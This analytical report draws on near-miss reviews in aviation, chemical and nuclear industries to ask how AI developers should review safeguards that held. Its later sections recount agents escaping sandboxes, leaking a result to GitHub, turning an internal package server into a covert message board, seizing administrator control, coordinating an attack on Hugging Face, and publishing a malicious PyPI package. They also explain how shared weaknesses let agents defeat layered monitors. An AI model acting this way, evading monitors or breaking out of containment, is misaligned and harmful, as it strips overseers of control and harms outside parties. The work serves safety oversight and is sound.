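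Rocket launches appear to show the opposite pattern. Madsen and Desai's *Failing to Learn?* (2010) found that organisations learned more effectively from failed launches than from successful ones. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, they analysed more than 4,600 launches between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. They estimated that after a year, organisations retained 89% of what they had learned from failures but 34% of what they had learned from successes. These percentages come from a statistical model of later launches, not from tests of what engineers remembered. The researchers say in University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) that they found little significant learning from success, but they do not rule it out in other settings.

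They illustrate their finding with two space shuttle flights. In 2002, insulating foam broke off during the launch of Atlantis and damaged a rocket booster. The mission succeeded, and NASA investigated very little. When foam broke off during the launch of Columbia in January 2003, it led to the loss of the shuttle and its crew of seven. A major investigation followed and recommended 29 changes.

Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) looked for the same pattern in the records of American airlines. They found that airlines improved after accidents and after near misses where the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger. As in the framing experiments, people seem to learn from a near miss when they can see how it might have ended. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that people at NASA recognised more near misses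 when leaders emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency, and when the organisation stressed the importance of the project.

### A flaw in the statistics

Much of the research on operating records uses a regression that predicts each outcome from the numbers of earlier successes and failures. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* shows that this method can produce strong apparent evidence of learning from failure in random data, where nobody has learned anything.

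The reason is easiest to see when launches fail purely by chance. Launches with the same number of earlier failures form a run of successes that ends in a failure, so the failure always comes when the count of past successes is highest. The regression therefore estimates that each success makes failure on the next launch more likely. Because the overall failure rate is not rising, the regression offsets this by estimating that each past failure makes another less likely. A second problem is that the usual significance tests give false positives far too often on running totals.

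The same paper applies the method to records of liver transplants in the United States. The apparent benefit of past failures was highly significant, but only about half as large as the benefit the method found in random data. The paper then uses a simpler test that avoids both problems. After a death within a day of one transplant, such a death was no less likely at the next and, if anything, more likely.

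The flaw makes it look as if people learn from failures but not from successes, which is what Madsen and Desai found for rockets. Their result may still be correct, because they used additional controls that could have reduced the bias, and nobody reran their analysis for the transplant paper. The surgeons' result is the opposite, so this bias does not explain it, although the significance tests could still be unreliable. The surgeons' result also depends on how well the analysis allowed for differences between patients, since a surgeon who treats sicker patients will have more deaths both before and after any operation.

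In the University of Colorado Denver release, Desai cites airlines as an industry that learns, because older airlines have more experience of failure and fewer accidents. Selection could also explain this pattern, since airlines that responded badly to accidents may have gone out of business before they grew old.

### Why the results seem to conflict

Soldiers seemed to benefit from reviewing their successes, and surgeons improved as their successes accumulated. Rocket organisations, however, appeared to learn very little from success, and participants who read about near misses took more risks. One possible explanation for these differences is that people learn useful lessons from success when they review it in a structured way, and become overconfident when they do not.

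The rocket records fit this explanation well. If NASA's treatment of Atlantis and Columbia was typical, people investigated the failures in those records and ignored the successes. The apparent advantage of failure could therefore come from the investigations.

The two sets of experiments fit it less well than they first appear to. Every soldier had some kind of review, and those who reviewed only failures still improved by 17 points. Nobody measured the soldiers' confidence, so the experiment does not show that unreviewed successes made them complacent. Nobody carried out a review in the near-miss experiments. The vulnerable description simply gave participants a conclusion that a good review might have reached.

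The surgeons' results are the hardest to explain. Hospitals commonly review deaths more closely than routine successes. If these hospitals did, their surgeons learned more from successes, which were reviewed less closely, than from deaths.

Another explanation is that practising a skill is different from judging a risk. A successful operation gives a surgeon practice and shows which techniques work, with or without a formal review. A near miss gives people only some evidence about how dangerous a situation is, and they tend to misread it. The same surgeon could become better at operating and too relaxed about a rare complication. This explanation fits the findings on surgeons and the near-miss experiments better, but it is also untested. None of these studies can separate the two explanations, because none randomly assigned people to review or not review a success, a near miss or a failure,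 and then measured both their performance and their willingness to take risks.

### What the studies leave open for AI teams

None of the participants were AI developers reviewing a safeguard. The NASA employees and contractors are probably the most similar, because they also work on complex systems that seldom fail. The near-miss experiments are also more relevant, because a success review is mainly a judgement about risk. Developers need to know whether a safeguard would hold again, and the soldiers' navigation scores are weak evidence of whether reviews help people judge that.

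Ellis and Davidi limit their findings to tasks with definite right and wrong answers, though they expect the findings to extend to other tasks with clear feedback. A soldier knows whether he reached a point on the route, but an AI developer may not know whether a run succeeded. Anthropic, for example, did not find the January incident until August. A team that carefully reviewed those evaluations as successes might have explained in detail a success that had not happened.

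The soldiers and surgeons were also reviewing their own work, whereas an AI team reviews the behaviour of a system it built. If engineers see the system's success as their own, the theory behind the surgeons' study predicts that they will give their design too much credit. If they see it as the model's, they may dismiss it as luck, which would sometimes be correct, as with a model that stood down once and rarely did so again. Nobody has tested which view is more common.

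AI developers could run the missing experiment by giving several teams the same transcripts of runs that ended without harm, asking only some of the teams to do a structured review, and having every team predict how often each safeguard would hold if the run were repeated. They could then repeat the runs to see whether the reviews had made the predictions more accurate.

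## How other industries review events in which the defences worked

Several industries review events that ended well, although few have tested whether these reviews prevent harm. Most of the procedures rely on people's accounts. Chemical companies also count how often a safety device has to act, and analysts at the US nuclear regulator estimate how likely an event was to end in disaster. That estimate comes closest to what a reviewer of an AI safeguard wants to know, but it requires information that AI developers mostly lack.

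### The Army's after-action review

US Army units hold an after-action review when a training exercise or operation ends, whether it went well or badly, so the outcome doesn't determine which ones are reviewed.

In the U.S. Army's (2013) format, a facilitator and the participants first go over what was supposed to happen, using the commander's intent and the written orders. They then establish what did happen, discuss what was right or wrong with it, and decide how to do the task next time. This gives them a list of strengths to keep and weaknesses to correct. The U.S. Army's *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025) announces a newer circular that also covers how to follow up. The best evidence of benefit comes from the Israeli field experiment, which gave some support for discussing successes alongside failures.

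The review needs a record of what people intended and participants who can explain what they did. An AI developer can easily produce the record by writing down, before a run, which limits apply and which safeguards should enforce them. Engineers can attend the review and explain their actions, but a model asked about an old run may construct a plausible story from the transcript rather than remember its reasons.

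### Confidential reports and observed flights

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects accounts of events that might otherwise go unrecorded. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers in the United States have used it to report hazards and their own mistakes in confidence. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the system, but NASA runs it, so people don't have to report their mistakes to the body that can punish them. The FAA also generally waives penalties for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. NASA's analysts read the reports, sometimes call the reporter for details, remove names and alert whoever can fix an urgent hazard.

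Readers can learn from a good report how a crew caught a mistake, but they can't tell from the reports how often crews do so, because nobody knows how many events go unreported. A rise in reports could mean either more danger or more trust in the reporting system. These problems also make it hard to show how many accidents the reports have prevented.

AI developers could easily ask their engineers for such reports. But they have no equivalent of NASA, an outside body that receives reports from the whole industry and has no power to punish. Sidhu and colleagues explain that California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. That requirement applies to companies and doesn't give engineers a confidential way to describe a near miss.

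Airlines also observe flights on which nothing has gone wrong. In a Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), trained observers sit in the cockpit on ordinary flights and record the difficulties the crew meets, the errors it makes and how it deals with each. Crews agree to be observed, the notes carry no names, and the airline promises not to discipline anyone over them. After enough flights, the airline can estimate how often a particular error occurs and how often crews correct it before it has consequences. Continental Airlines found far fewer unstable approaches to landing in its audit of 2000 than in its audit of 1996. It had no comparison group, though, so the audits may not have caused the improvement.

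LOSA is probably the easiest of these procedures for an AI developer to copy, because a transcript already contains most of what an observer would record. The developer could draw a random sample of ordinary runs and have people note each step towards a limit and whatever stopped it. The sample has to be random because flagged transcripts contain only the kinds of behaviour a monitor can detect. Reading transcripts afterwards also cannot change what the agent did, whereas pilots may fly more carefully with an observer in the cockpit.

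### Excellence reports and functional resonance

Learning from Excellence began in 2014 in the intensive care unit of Birmingham Children's Hospital in England. Staff who see a colleague do something excellent fill in a short form, and the colleague receives a copy. Staff then discuss some of the cases, asking what made the good work possible and how to make it more common. A later project in the same unit used these reports to encourage good antibiotic prescribing and recorded an improvement, but it had no comparison group.

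The programme relies on people noticing good work, and they are more likely to notice a dramatic rescue than the routine check that would have made it unnecessary. An AI developer could use excellence reports for the people around a system, such as an engineer who questions an odd alert. The reports are much less useful for the model, because praise may encourage a nurse to repeat what she did, but a model's later conduct will not change unless its developer uses the episode in training.

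Cooper describes Hollnagel's functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) as the New View's only method of its own. It has no fixed trigger, so analysts can apply it to any task, including one that has always gone well. They interview the people who do the work and break the task into functions. Each function has up to six aspects: its input, its output, the conditions that must hold first, the resources it uses, whatever controls it, and its timing. The analysts then ask how each function varies in practice, how variations in several functions could combine, and how to dampen the dangerous combinations.

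AISI's response to the alarm on 28 July can serve as an example. The function is stopping the runs, its input is the alarm, and its output is that the agents no longer act. A precondition is that somebody has the authority to end an evaluation. Staff on duty are a resource, a written procedure would be a control, and the timing depends on how fast the data is leaving. An analyst would ask what happens when problems that might do little harm alone occur together, such as a late alarm while the person with authority is asleep.

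AI developers have the engineers and documents that this analysis needs. FRAM normally produces a diagram without probabilities, so analysts can use it to identify how a response might fail but not how likely that is. Cooper's complaint that nobody has shown a reduction in accidents applies here too.

### Counting demands on safety systems

Refineries and chemical plants have devices that act only when something else has gone wrong, such as a valve that opens to release excess pressure. The American Petroleum Institute's *API Recommended Practice 754* (2024) divides the industry's safety indicators into four tiers. Tiers 1 and 2 cover releases that cause harm or exceed set amounts, and Tier 4 covers upkeep such as training and inspections. Tier 3 covers events that challenged the plant's barriers but did not cause a Tier 1 or Tier 2 release, including occasions when a safety device had to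 act, known as demands on safety systems.

The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) counts a demand on a shutdown system whenever a valid signal calls for it to act, whether or not it responds. A relief valve faces a demand both when it opens at the right pressure and when it stays shut but should have opened. A valve that stays shut on 2 of 40 demands has failed 5% of the time.

Managers can also use the count to judge the rest of the plant, because a well-run process should rarely need its relief valves. Even when a valve works, its opening can be a sign of a problem with whatever raised the pressure. CCPS recommends that companies decide how thoroughly to investigate a near miss by considering what could have happened as well as what did, which should reduce outcome bias.

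CCPS also counts broken safeguards that had not yet been needed. One of its examples is a rupture disk (a thin plate designed to burst under pressure) that still had its shipping cover on. Without an inspection, the plant could have run for years with no sign that the disk would not work.

Evidence that these counts prevent accidents is thin. *Tier 3 Indicators* reduced 470 candidate measures for oil terminals and pipelines to 44, and ranked demands on instrumented safety systems highest. The ranking was based on selection criteria, not on evidence that plants which counted demands had fewer accidents. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) cautions that even forward-looking measures do not predict the future. Better evidence would be hard to get from the industry's annual survey, which collects only Tier 1 and 2 measures. The American Petroleum Institute requires companies that follow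 its practice to use Tier 3 measures too, but each company defines its own.

AI developers can count many of the times a safeguard worked, because a sandbox can log every connection it blocks and every permission it refuses. Failures are harder to count. At a chemical plant, a pressure gauge shows when a relief valve should have opened, even if it stayed shut. But when a monitor misses a harmful action, there is no record that it had anything to catch, so the developer needs a second source, such as a sample of transcripts that people have read.

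Developers would also need a rule for counting repeated attempts. If 500 agents working on the same task all try one blocked address, that could count as 500 demands on the barrier or as one repeated demand. Sidhu and colleagues list a similar question, whether recurrences of one failure count as one incident or many, among the open problems in AI. CCPS has a rule for one such case. If inspectors find that a pressure vessel's wall is too thin at several points, they record one event. A developer could report both the number of attempts and the number of distinct methods the agents tried, since 500 identical attempts are little evidence of how the barrier would perform against a new method.

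### How close an event came to core damage

A count of demands gives each one the same weight, although some leave many defences in reserve and others leave one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates US nuclear power plants, tries to measure this difference in its Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) programme. Its analysts take events in which the reactor's fuel was not damaged and calculate how likely core damage was, given what had already failed.

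An independent committee recommended this kind of analysis in 1978. The NRC set up the programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). From the start, its main purpose was to estimate the risk from all operating plants together rather than grade individual ones.

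The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the steps. Plants must send the NRC a report when certain things go wrong, and a contractor checks each report against a list of criteria, such as a loss of outside power or the failure of a safety system. About 85% of reports go no further. For the rest, an analyst either shows by a simple calculation that the risk was low or adapts a computer model of that plant to match the event. The analyst considers what the crew could have done to recover, tests the uncertain assumptions and sends the result to colleagues for review. The plant's operator then has 30 days to comment before the NRC publishes the analysis.

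If an event such as a loss of outside power required a nuclear plant's defences to act, analysts calculate the probability that core damage would follow. If a safeguard was broken but no event required it, they calculate how much its absence raised the probability of core damage while it was out of service. Suppose the annual probability of core damage is 1 in 100,000 with a certain pump working and 5 in 100,000 without it. If the pump was out of service for three months, the increase is a quarter of 4 in 100,000, or 1 in 100,000.

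The NRC calls an event a precursor if its estimated risk of core damage is at least 1 in a million. The threshold is higher for an event that triggers the defences at a plant where an ordinary shutdown without certain cooling systems would already exceed that risk. A precursor is "important" from 1 in 10,000 and "significant" from 1 in 1,000. The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, analysts evaluated 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005, of which 262 passed the lowest threshold and 26 passed 1 in 1,000.

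The most recent significant precursor on the NRC's list occurred in 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where safeguards were broken but no accident tested them. Staff found cracked nozzles and damage to the lid of the reactor vessel. They also found that debris might have blocked the emergency cooling system and that its pumps might have been degraded. The NRC assessed these problems together and put the increase in risk at 6 in 1,000.

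Analysts also look for problems that overlapped in time. If a diesel generator fails its monthly test, they may conclude that it had been useless since the last successful test, and then check whether the plant's other generator was out for maintenance during that month. Each outage might look minor in its own report. An AI developer could similarly check whether an agent had an unnecessary permission in the same week that a monitor was switched off.

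It is hard to tell how much safer the programme has made nuclear plants. In *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, NRC analyst Hunter (2025) counts 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began, and finds no increasing trend. Hunter takes this as a sign that plants' risk management and the NRC's oversight are working. But the count doesn't show what the ASP programme itself contributed, and reactor closures could explain part of the low total.

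The same report gives a stronger reason to weigh events instead of counting them. Two of the 74 precursors account for about 65% of the total risk. A manager who tracked only the yearly number of precursors would have given those two the same weight as the others.

### Two remaining barriers

The central calculation is a conditional probability, the chance that a system's remaining defences fail given that an event has already defeated the others. Suppose two defences remain. The first fails in 10% of the cases that challenge it, and the second in 2%. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, or 1 in 500.

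Barriers often share a weakness, however. Suppose the second barrier fails in 10% of the cases in which the first one does. The chance of harm is now 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1 in 100, which is five times as high. The general rule is:

probability of harm = probability that the first barrier fails × probability that the second fails, given that the first has failed

Testing each barrier separately would not reveal this problem. If engineers presented both barriers with the same 1,000 challenges, the first would fail 100 times and the second 20 times in either version of the example. Both would fail on about two of the challenges if they were independent, but on about ten if they shared the weakness. The reviewer therefore needs to know how the barriers performed in the same events.

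### The storm at Duane Arnold

On 10 August 2020, a storm with winds of up to about 130 miles per hour damaged all six power lines that supplied the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa. The reactor shut down automatically. Its fuel still gave off heat and had to be cooled, and two diesel generators supplied the power for this. About ten hours later, debris in the water supply clogged a strainer and reduced the flow of cooling water to one of the generators. Operators bypassed the strainer, and the generator kept running. Outside power returned to the safety equipment about 25 hours after the plant lost it.

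Inspectors found no violation of more than minor significance, so an investigator looking for mistakes would have had little to report. Yet Hunter (2021), in *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho*, estimated the probability of core damage at 8 in 10,000. This was more than 400 times the threshold for a precursor at that plant and just below the level the NRC calls significant.

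To reach this figure, Hunter treated the loss of outside power and the clogged strainer as certain, because they had happened. Hunter also ruled out an early return of outside power, because the lines had stayed down for most of a day. But equipment that had worked was given its usual chance of failing, so the calculation included the possibility of generator failure even though both generators had run throughout. The largest single contribution, about 35% of the total, came from a sequence in which both generators and two separate systems that pump water into the reactor fail, and nobody restores power within half an hour.

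The analysis is meant to estimate how often core damage would follow if the same event happened many times. A single event without core damage is little evidence of that frequency, though it may make the analysis seem to underrate the generators.

The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. Hunter gave a 90% range of 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 1,000 for uncertainty in the model's inputs, then changed some of the assumptions one at a time:

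| Assumption | Estimated probability of core damage |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 0.0008 |
| No credit for portable backup equipment | 0.0078 |
| Staff five times as likely to make mistakes with that equipment | 0.0019 |
| Generator with the bypassed strainer twice as likely to fail | 0.0015 |
| Staff one-fifth as likely to make mistakes with the backup equipment | 0.00058 |

Six of the nine changes that Hunter tried would have moved the event into the significant category, so the event's category is much less certain than the finding that it was a close call. The first change, which concerned portable generators and pumps, had by far the largest effect. The NRC had ordered plants to provide this equipment in 2012. Counting it reduced the estimate about tenfold, although nobody used it that day and the data on its reliability were poor.

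The event also showed that the standard computer model left out the operators' ability to bypass a clogged strainer. Hunter added it, with a 1 in 1,000 chance that they would fail to do it in time. Reviewing a success can reveal a defence that nobody had counted on, as well as one that was weaker than people thought.

Luck also played a part, because a grid disturbance had started both generators 14 minutes before the power failed, so they took over almost at once. This kept certain steam valves open, which let operators remove heat by the plant's normal route and reduced the demand on its relief valves. Hunter describes this effect but does not explicitly include it in the calculation.

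The plant's barriers were not independent. Debris affected the cooling water for both generators, and the pressure difference across the second strainer reached 11 pounds per square inch, against a limit of 15. Hunter replaced the model's general figure for shared failures with one for environmental causes, under which about one in eight events that clog a strainer would clog both. The NRC (2021) also pointed out, in a notice to all US nuclear plants, that the generators needed the cooling water and the pumps that supplied it needed power from the generators, so losing either could mean losing both.

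For that notice, NRC staff examined how a similar storm would affect eight other plants. They found no reason for immediate action, but identified features that would considerably reduce the risk, such as another source of cooling water or an extra generator that did not need the same water. Plants that had never experienced such an event got specific advice from it, even though every essential function had survived and the notice could not require them to do anything.

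### Applying the calculation to AI containment

An analysis like Hunter's requires a defined harm, a list of the barriers against it, a failure rate for each barrier, and some knowledge of what the barriers share. AI developers can supply the first two more easily than the others. They would have to choose a specific harm, such as unauthorised entry into an outside system, because "harm" alone is too vague for the calculation. They know most of their barriers because they installed them, although Duane Arnold's model shows that even a well-studied system can have defences missing from the list.

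Compared with the NRC, AI developers most lack data on failure rates. The NRC can draw on decades of records from many similar pumps and generators. An AI developer usually has only a short record from its own systems, and each new model may make that record obsolete. For example, a simulated company network stopped GPT-5.6 Sol but not its successors, so it had no single failure rate. However, a developer can repeat a run hundreds of times, which a nuclear operator cannot do with a storm.

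AI safeguards can also share weaknesses that are easy to overlook. If staff review a run only when a monitor flags it, they will miss every harmful run that the monitor misses. If the monitor misses 10% of harmful actions, at least 10% will get through, however careful the staff are. Two monitors built on the same language model may overlook the same things, and monitors that all rely on an agent's reasoning text will all be less effective if the agent leaves its plan out of that text.

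Even barriers with nothing in common can fail together, because a capable agent is more likely to defeat each of them. Suppose one run in five involves a strong agent, which gets past the first barrier half the time and the second a tenth of the time, and weak agents never get past either. Across all runs, the first barrier fails 10% of the time and the second 2%, as in the earlier example. A developer who assumed independence would estimate a 0.2% chance that both fail. The true figure is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1%, because any agent that has beaten the first barrier must be strong. If the developer replaces every weak agent with a strong one, the figure rises to 5%, although neither barrier has changed.

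The nuclear analogy needs care mainly because debris does not search for the weakest strainer, while an AI agent may try one barrier after another and keep using whatever works. Failure rates from ordinary use could therefore greatly underestimate how often barriers would fail against an agent that is trying to get out.

Given these gaps, a developer that published a single probability would be claiming more than it knew, and a range would be more honest. If a monitor misses between 10% and 50% of harmful actions, and a human reviewer then misses between 2% and 20% of those, the chance that a harmful action gets past both is between 0.2% and 10%. That range is too wide to show that the system is safe, but it shows where better measurements would help.

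A reviewer can apply part of the method without any numbers, by listing which barriers had failed, which were left, and what the remaining ones had in common. When an AISI agent proposed malicious code, the only barrier left was a maintainer outside AISI's containment, so the probability of harm was the chance that a maintainer would approve the code. Nobody knows that chance, but a reviewer who wrote down "one barrier left, outside our control" would have identified a serious event even though no harm followed.

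## Published cases in which AI safeguards held, wholly or in part

The same five questions apply to every published case: which safeguard was tested, what stopped or limited the harm, how anyone noticed, what would probably have happened otherwise, and how strong the evidence is that the safeguard was responsible. Nearly all the detailed accounts come from investigations of failures, so they cannot show how often safeguards hold. Several of the events look like successes only if the account leaves out what happened later.

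### A pause during limited use

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had given a small number of staff a model trained to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI monitored this use, and the model acted in ways that the company's existing tests had not caught, such as getting out of a sandbox. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long runs. It also added a monitor that reads a whole run instead of judging each action separately, and that can pause the run and alert the user. OpenAI restored limited access after testing these changes by replaying some of the earlier situations.

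The sandbox failed, but the limit on access and the ability to pause both worked. Without those two safeguards, OpenAI would probably have exposed more people to the same faults before finding them.

It is less clear whether the monitoring helped. OpenAI says it found the problems because use was limited and monitored, but it doesn't say who or what noticed them. An automated monitor that raised an alarm could do the same for thousands of users, but an engineer who happened to look at the right run might miss the next problem.

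The pause also could not undo the leak that had already happened. After escaping its sandbox, the model had posted on GitHub its result from a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, although it had been told to share results only on the company's internal chat. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already copied the method. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing. The leak did no obvious damage because it contained a better way of training a model, but if it had contained passwords or private data, closing the post would not have made them secret again.

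The sandbox's earlier record had partly measured how soon previous models gave up, since this one got out only after trying for an hour.

A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that a model searching for a way out finds one after an hour on average, and is equally likely to find it at any moment. The chance that it has not escaped after searching for a time *t* is then:

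chance of no escape = e^(−*t* / 1 hour)

A model that gives up after one minute escapes in about 1.7% of runs. Twenty such runs total only 20 minutes of searching, so there is a 72% chance that none ends in an escape. A model that searches the same sandbox for a full hour escapes 63% of the time. A developer that recorded only "20 runs, no escapes" would have no warning of this, but it would have some if it also recorded how long the agents searched. The newer model may have been more skilful as well as more persistent, in which case the old record would look more reassuring than it should even with the searching time included.

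OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks after it began restoring access. This is encouraging, but the company would learn of most circumventions through those same safeguards, so some may have gone unnoticed. It also kept adjusting the monitor during those weeks to reduce unnecessary interruptions, so the result covers more than one version of the monitor.

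### A failed attempt in May

OpenAI published that account on 20 July, the same day its staff found evidence that agents in its cybersecurity evaluations had broken into Hugging Face. A restriction held in the earliest event in OpenAI's technical report on the intrusion.

On 8 May, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on files stored online. The agent had no internet access, which made the task impossible, though OpenAI had not intended that. After reasoning for a long time, the agent tried to get online through OpenAI's package repository, an internal server from which agents could install software. The attempt failed, but it left a file on the server.

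Four days later, an agent in another training run left a note on the server asking for a file it needed. On 13 May, other agents began finding such notes and adding their own, and the server became their message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the server, partly by using information from the board.

The restriction stopped a real attempt on 8 May but failed eighteen days later. OpenAI's account of the first attempt mentions no alarm, so the company may have missed its earliest chance to find the weakness.

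thezvi, in *What Happened*, argues that developers should monitor for such attempts and treat each one as a serious failure, even if it had no chance of success. The commentary also links the failed attempt to the message board, on the grounds that models discovered they could write to the server by failing to get online. OpenAI does not trace the first note to the earlier file, and the two agents were in different training runs, so this connection is unproven.

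The advice is sound either way. When a barrier blocks an attempt, the barrier has worked but the model's training has failed to prevent the attempt. Reviewers should record both facts and look for what led to the attempt. Here the cause was a broken task, which OpenAI could have repaired or removed without changing the barrier. Punishing the model for getting caught is riskier because, as thezvi acknowledges, the model may learn to evade the monitor.

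### The clean-up of the package repository

By 26 June, agents had gained administrator control of the repository. The next day, a security monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the research network. Staff traced the activity to an evaluation whose agents were using the repository as an improvised message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

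The agents carried on until the volume of their activity crashed the server late on 4 July. Another alert followed on 5 July, and this time staff found signs that somebody had taken over the repository. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the routes they knew about. OpenAI then switched to a new copy of the server, which also erased the message board. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

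The clean-up closed a known weakness and removed the access that agents had gained through it, as its designers intended. It also briefly stopped the agents from communicating. The leaders in charge had not understood that the agents were communicating, so they had little reason to check whether the agents could build another board.

The interruption lasted about three days, and much of that time passed before the evaluations restarted. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined transcripts from the evaluations that followed. The first run began on the evening of 7 July, and within about 20 hours some agents were communicating through the new server. The main message board appeared that night, and within a few hours more than 50 agents had posted over 1,000 messages there. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than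 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

A reviewer at noon on 8 July could have recorded that the server was repaired, there was no message board and evaluations were running normally. Even if accurate, that record would have been a poor guide to what happened the next day.

Erasing the messages also left the agents' habits unchanged. The research model behind most of the attack had been trained while the first board existed. OpenAI later examined one of the training runs that produced this model and found that serious forms of unauthorised communication had become more common as training went on. A model that had learned to look for such channels could look for another after staff deleted the messages. A reviewer assessing a clean-up therefore needs to check whether it removed the cause of the problem as well as the result.

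OpenAI staff already had the information that would have changed the response. One team had seen the message board in late May, and the staff who investigated the alert of 27 June had seen it too. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company says in a blog post published the same day that they "should have".

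### Three alerts and three decisions

Staff stopped the evaluations after a third alert, on 19 July, when OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual use of credentials connected with the repository. Early on 20 July, they disabled 311 sections of the repository that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. By then, the agents had administrator control of a research cluster, so they could probably have done much more if staff had let them continue.

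The monitoring had already produced alerts on 27 June and 5 July. After the first, staff let the evaluation continue. After the second, they repaired the server and restarted the evaluations two days later. Only after the third alert did they stop the evaluations and keep them stopped. Somebody who reviewed only the third alert would probably credit the monitoring, but the difference was what staff decided to do after it. A review of a monitor should therefore cover who receives its alerts and what they are prepared to do.

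The comparison is limited because the evidence grew more alarming each time. Staff who saw signs of a compromised cluster on 19 July had a stronger reason to stop than staff who saw odd network activity on 27 June. Still, the earlier staff had correctly identified what the agents were doing.

OpenAI has since changed its rules, and for the most severe alerts it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, staff found that the alarm was real, so under the new rule they would have had to pause the run if the alert counted as one of the most severe.

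The third alert also came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. The alert came too late to protect Hugging Face, but it reduced the damage to OpenAI's systems and helped OpenAI discover what its agents had done.

Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models, but on 29 July they found another version still in light use. A developer that relies on being able to stop a model should check afterwards that the shutdown was complete.

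### How the attack on Hugging Face ended

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and the attack ended, but the company's response may not deserve all the credit because activity had already fallen sharply. According to METR's transcripts, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time early on 12 July. The eleven that METR ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack had all stopped by then. METR does not know why, but suspects that some outside process ended them, because so many stopped together.

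There is good evidence that the lock-out worked against the remaining agents. Hugging Face's account gives the same date, and in the transcripts, agents discover that their credentials have stopped working and one tells the others on the message board.

The evidence that the lock-out would have stopped the attack at its height is much weaker. On 11 July, Hugging Face would have faced hundreds of agents directed by coordinators, and the agents had already shown they could find new credentials. By 13 July the coordinators were gone. If a fault in OpenAI's systems ended the coordinators' runs, that accident helped stop the attack.

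OpenAI's technical report describes a less noticed episode in which agents replaced a trusted software image on the package repository with an altered one. If the evaluation system had then started or restarted a machine that used this image, the machine could have run the agents' code. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did so. No safeguard is known to have intervened, so the outcome seems to have depended entirely on chance. This near miss is still worth recording because the same substitution could succeed another time if a machine happened to restart.

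### Agents that declined to join

Some agents found the message board and refused to take part in the attack. METR describes one whose trained conduct held when it saw what another agent was uploading to Hugging Face. It judged the upload malicious and decided to stay away.

METR's figures suggest that this was unusual. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. At most 53 stayed out, and some of these may have been busy with something else. But METR analyzed agents that took part in the message board, so it may have missed some that looked at the board and left. OpenAI says that some agents "walked away" but does not say how many.

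The choice of denominator makes a large difference here:

- About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. If it launched at least 20,000, no more than 3.5% took part.
- About 1,200 agents used the message board, and 58% of them took part.
- Among the 533 that were already on the board when the attack began, over 90% took part.

Most of the agents counted in the first figure never found the board and so had no attack to refuse, but a developer could still use that figure to claim that nearly all its agents had behaved well. The last figure comes closest to counting only the agents that faced a challenge.

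The refusals also did nothing to protect Hugging Face. METR searched its transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six genuine examples, but none of these agents alerted anyone. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others that they had no way to do it, although they did not look for one. A developer could give its agents an obvious way to report what they have seen, so that one agent that refuses could also warn staff about hundreds of others.

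In one exchange, an agent proposed emailing the real owner of a private dataset to ask for access, using a system the agents had broken into, and asked the other agents for their consent. A second agent objected that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulation of a person to get access, and the first agent dropped the plan. This is fairly good evidence that trained conduct prevented a harmful act, because the first agent's reasoning refers directly to the objection. But both agents were working with a group engaged in hacking, and METR found that ethical concerns very rarely limited what agents did.

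Other hesitations did not last. One agent planned to run code on Hugging Face's systems, recognised that this would be unauthorised, and paused. Another agent then posted a message that told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead. A transcript that ended at the pause would have appeared to show the agent standing down. As with the Anthropic research model that stopped its attack, one good decision is weak evidence of how often the model would make it.

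These findings are also less certain than the exact numbers make them seem. METR had six days to review over a thousand very long transcripts, so it relied on AI agents to read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR warns that the agents may have described the attackers' reasoning too charitably. The agreed scope of METR's review did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective.

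### Defences held by outsiders

People and companies outside the developer are sometimes the last defence. They have not agreed to take part in an AI evaluation and usually do not know that one is happening.

During an evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Obstacles to opening an account stopped its first attempts but not its later ones. According to the AI Incident Database's *Claude Mythos 5* page, the package was reportedly available for about an hour. Fifteen systems installed it in that time. One of them leaked credentials, which Anthropic reports the model used to get into a security company's database.

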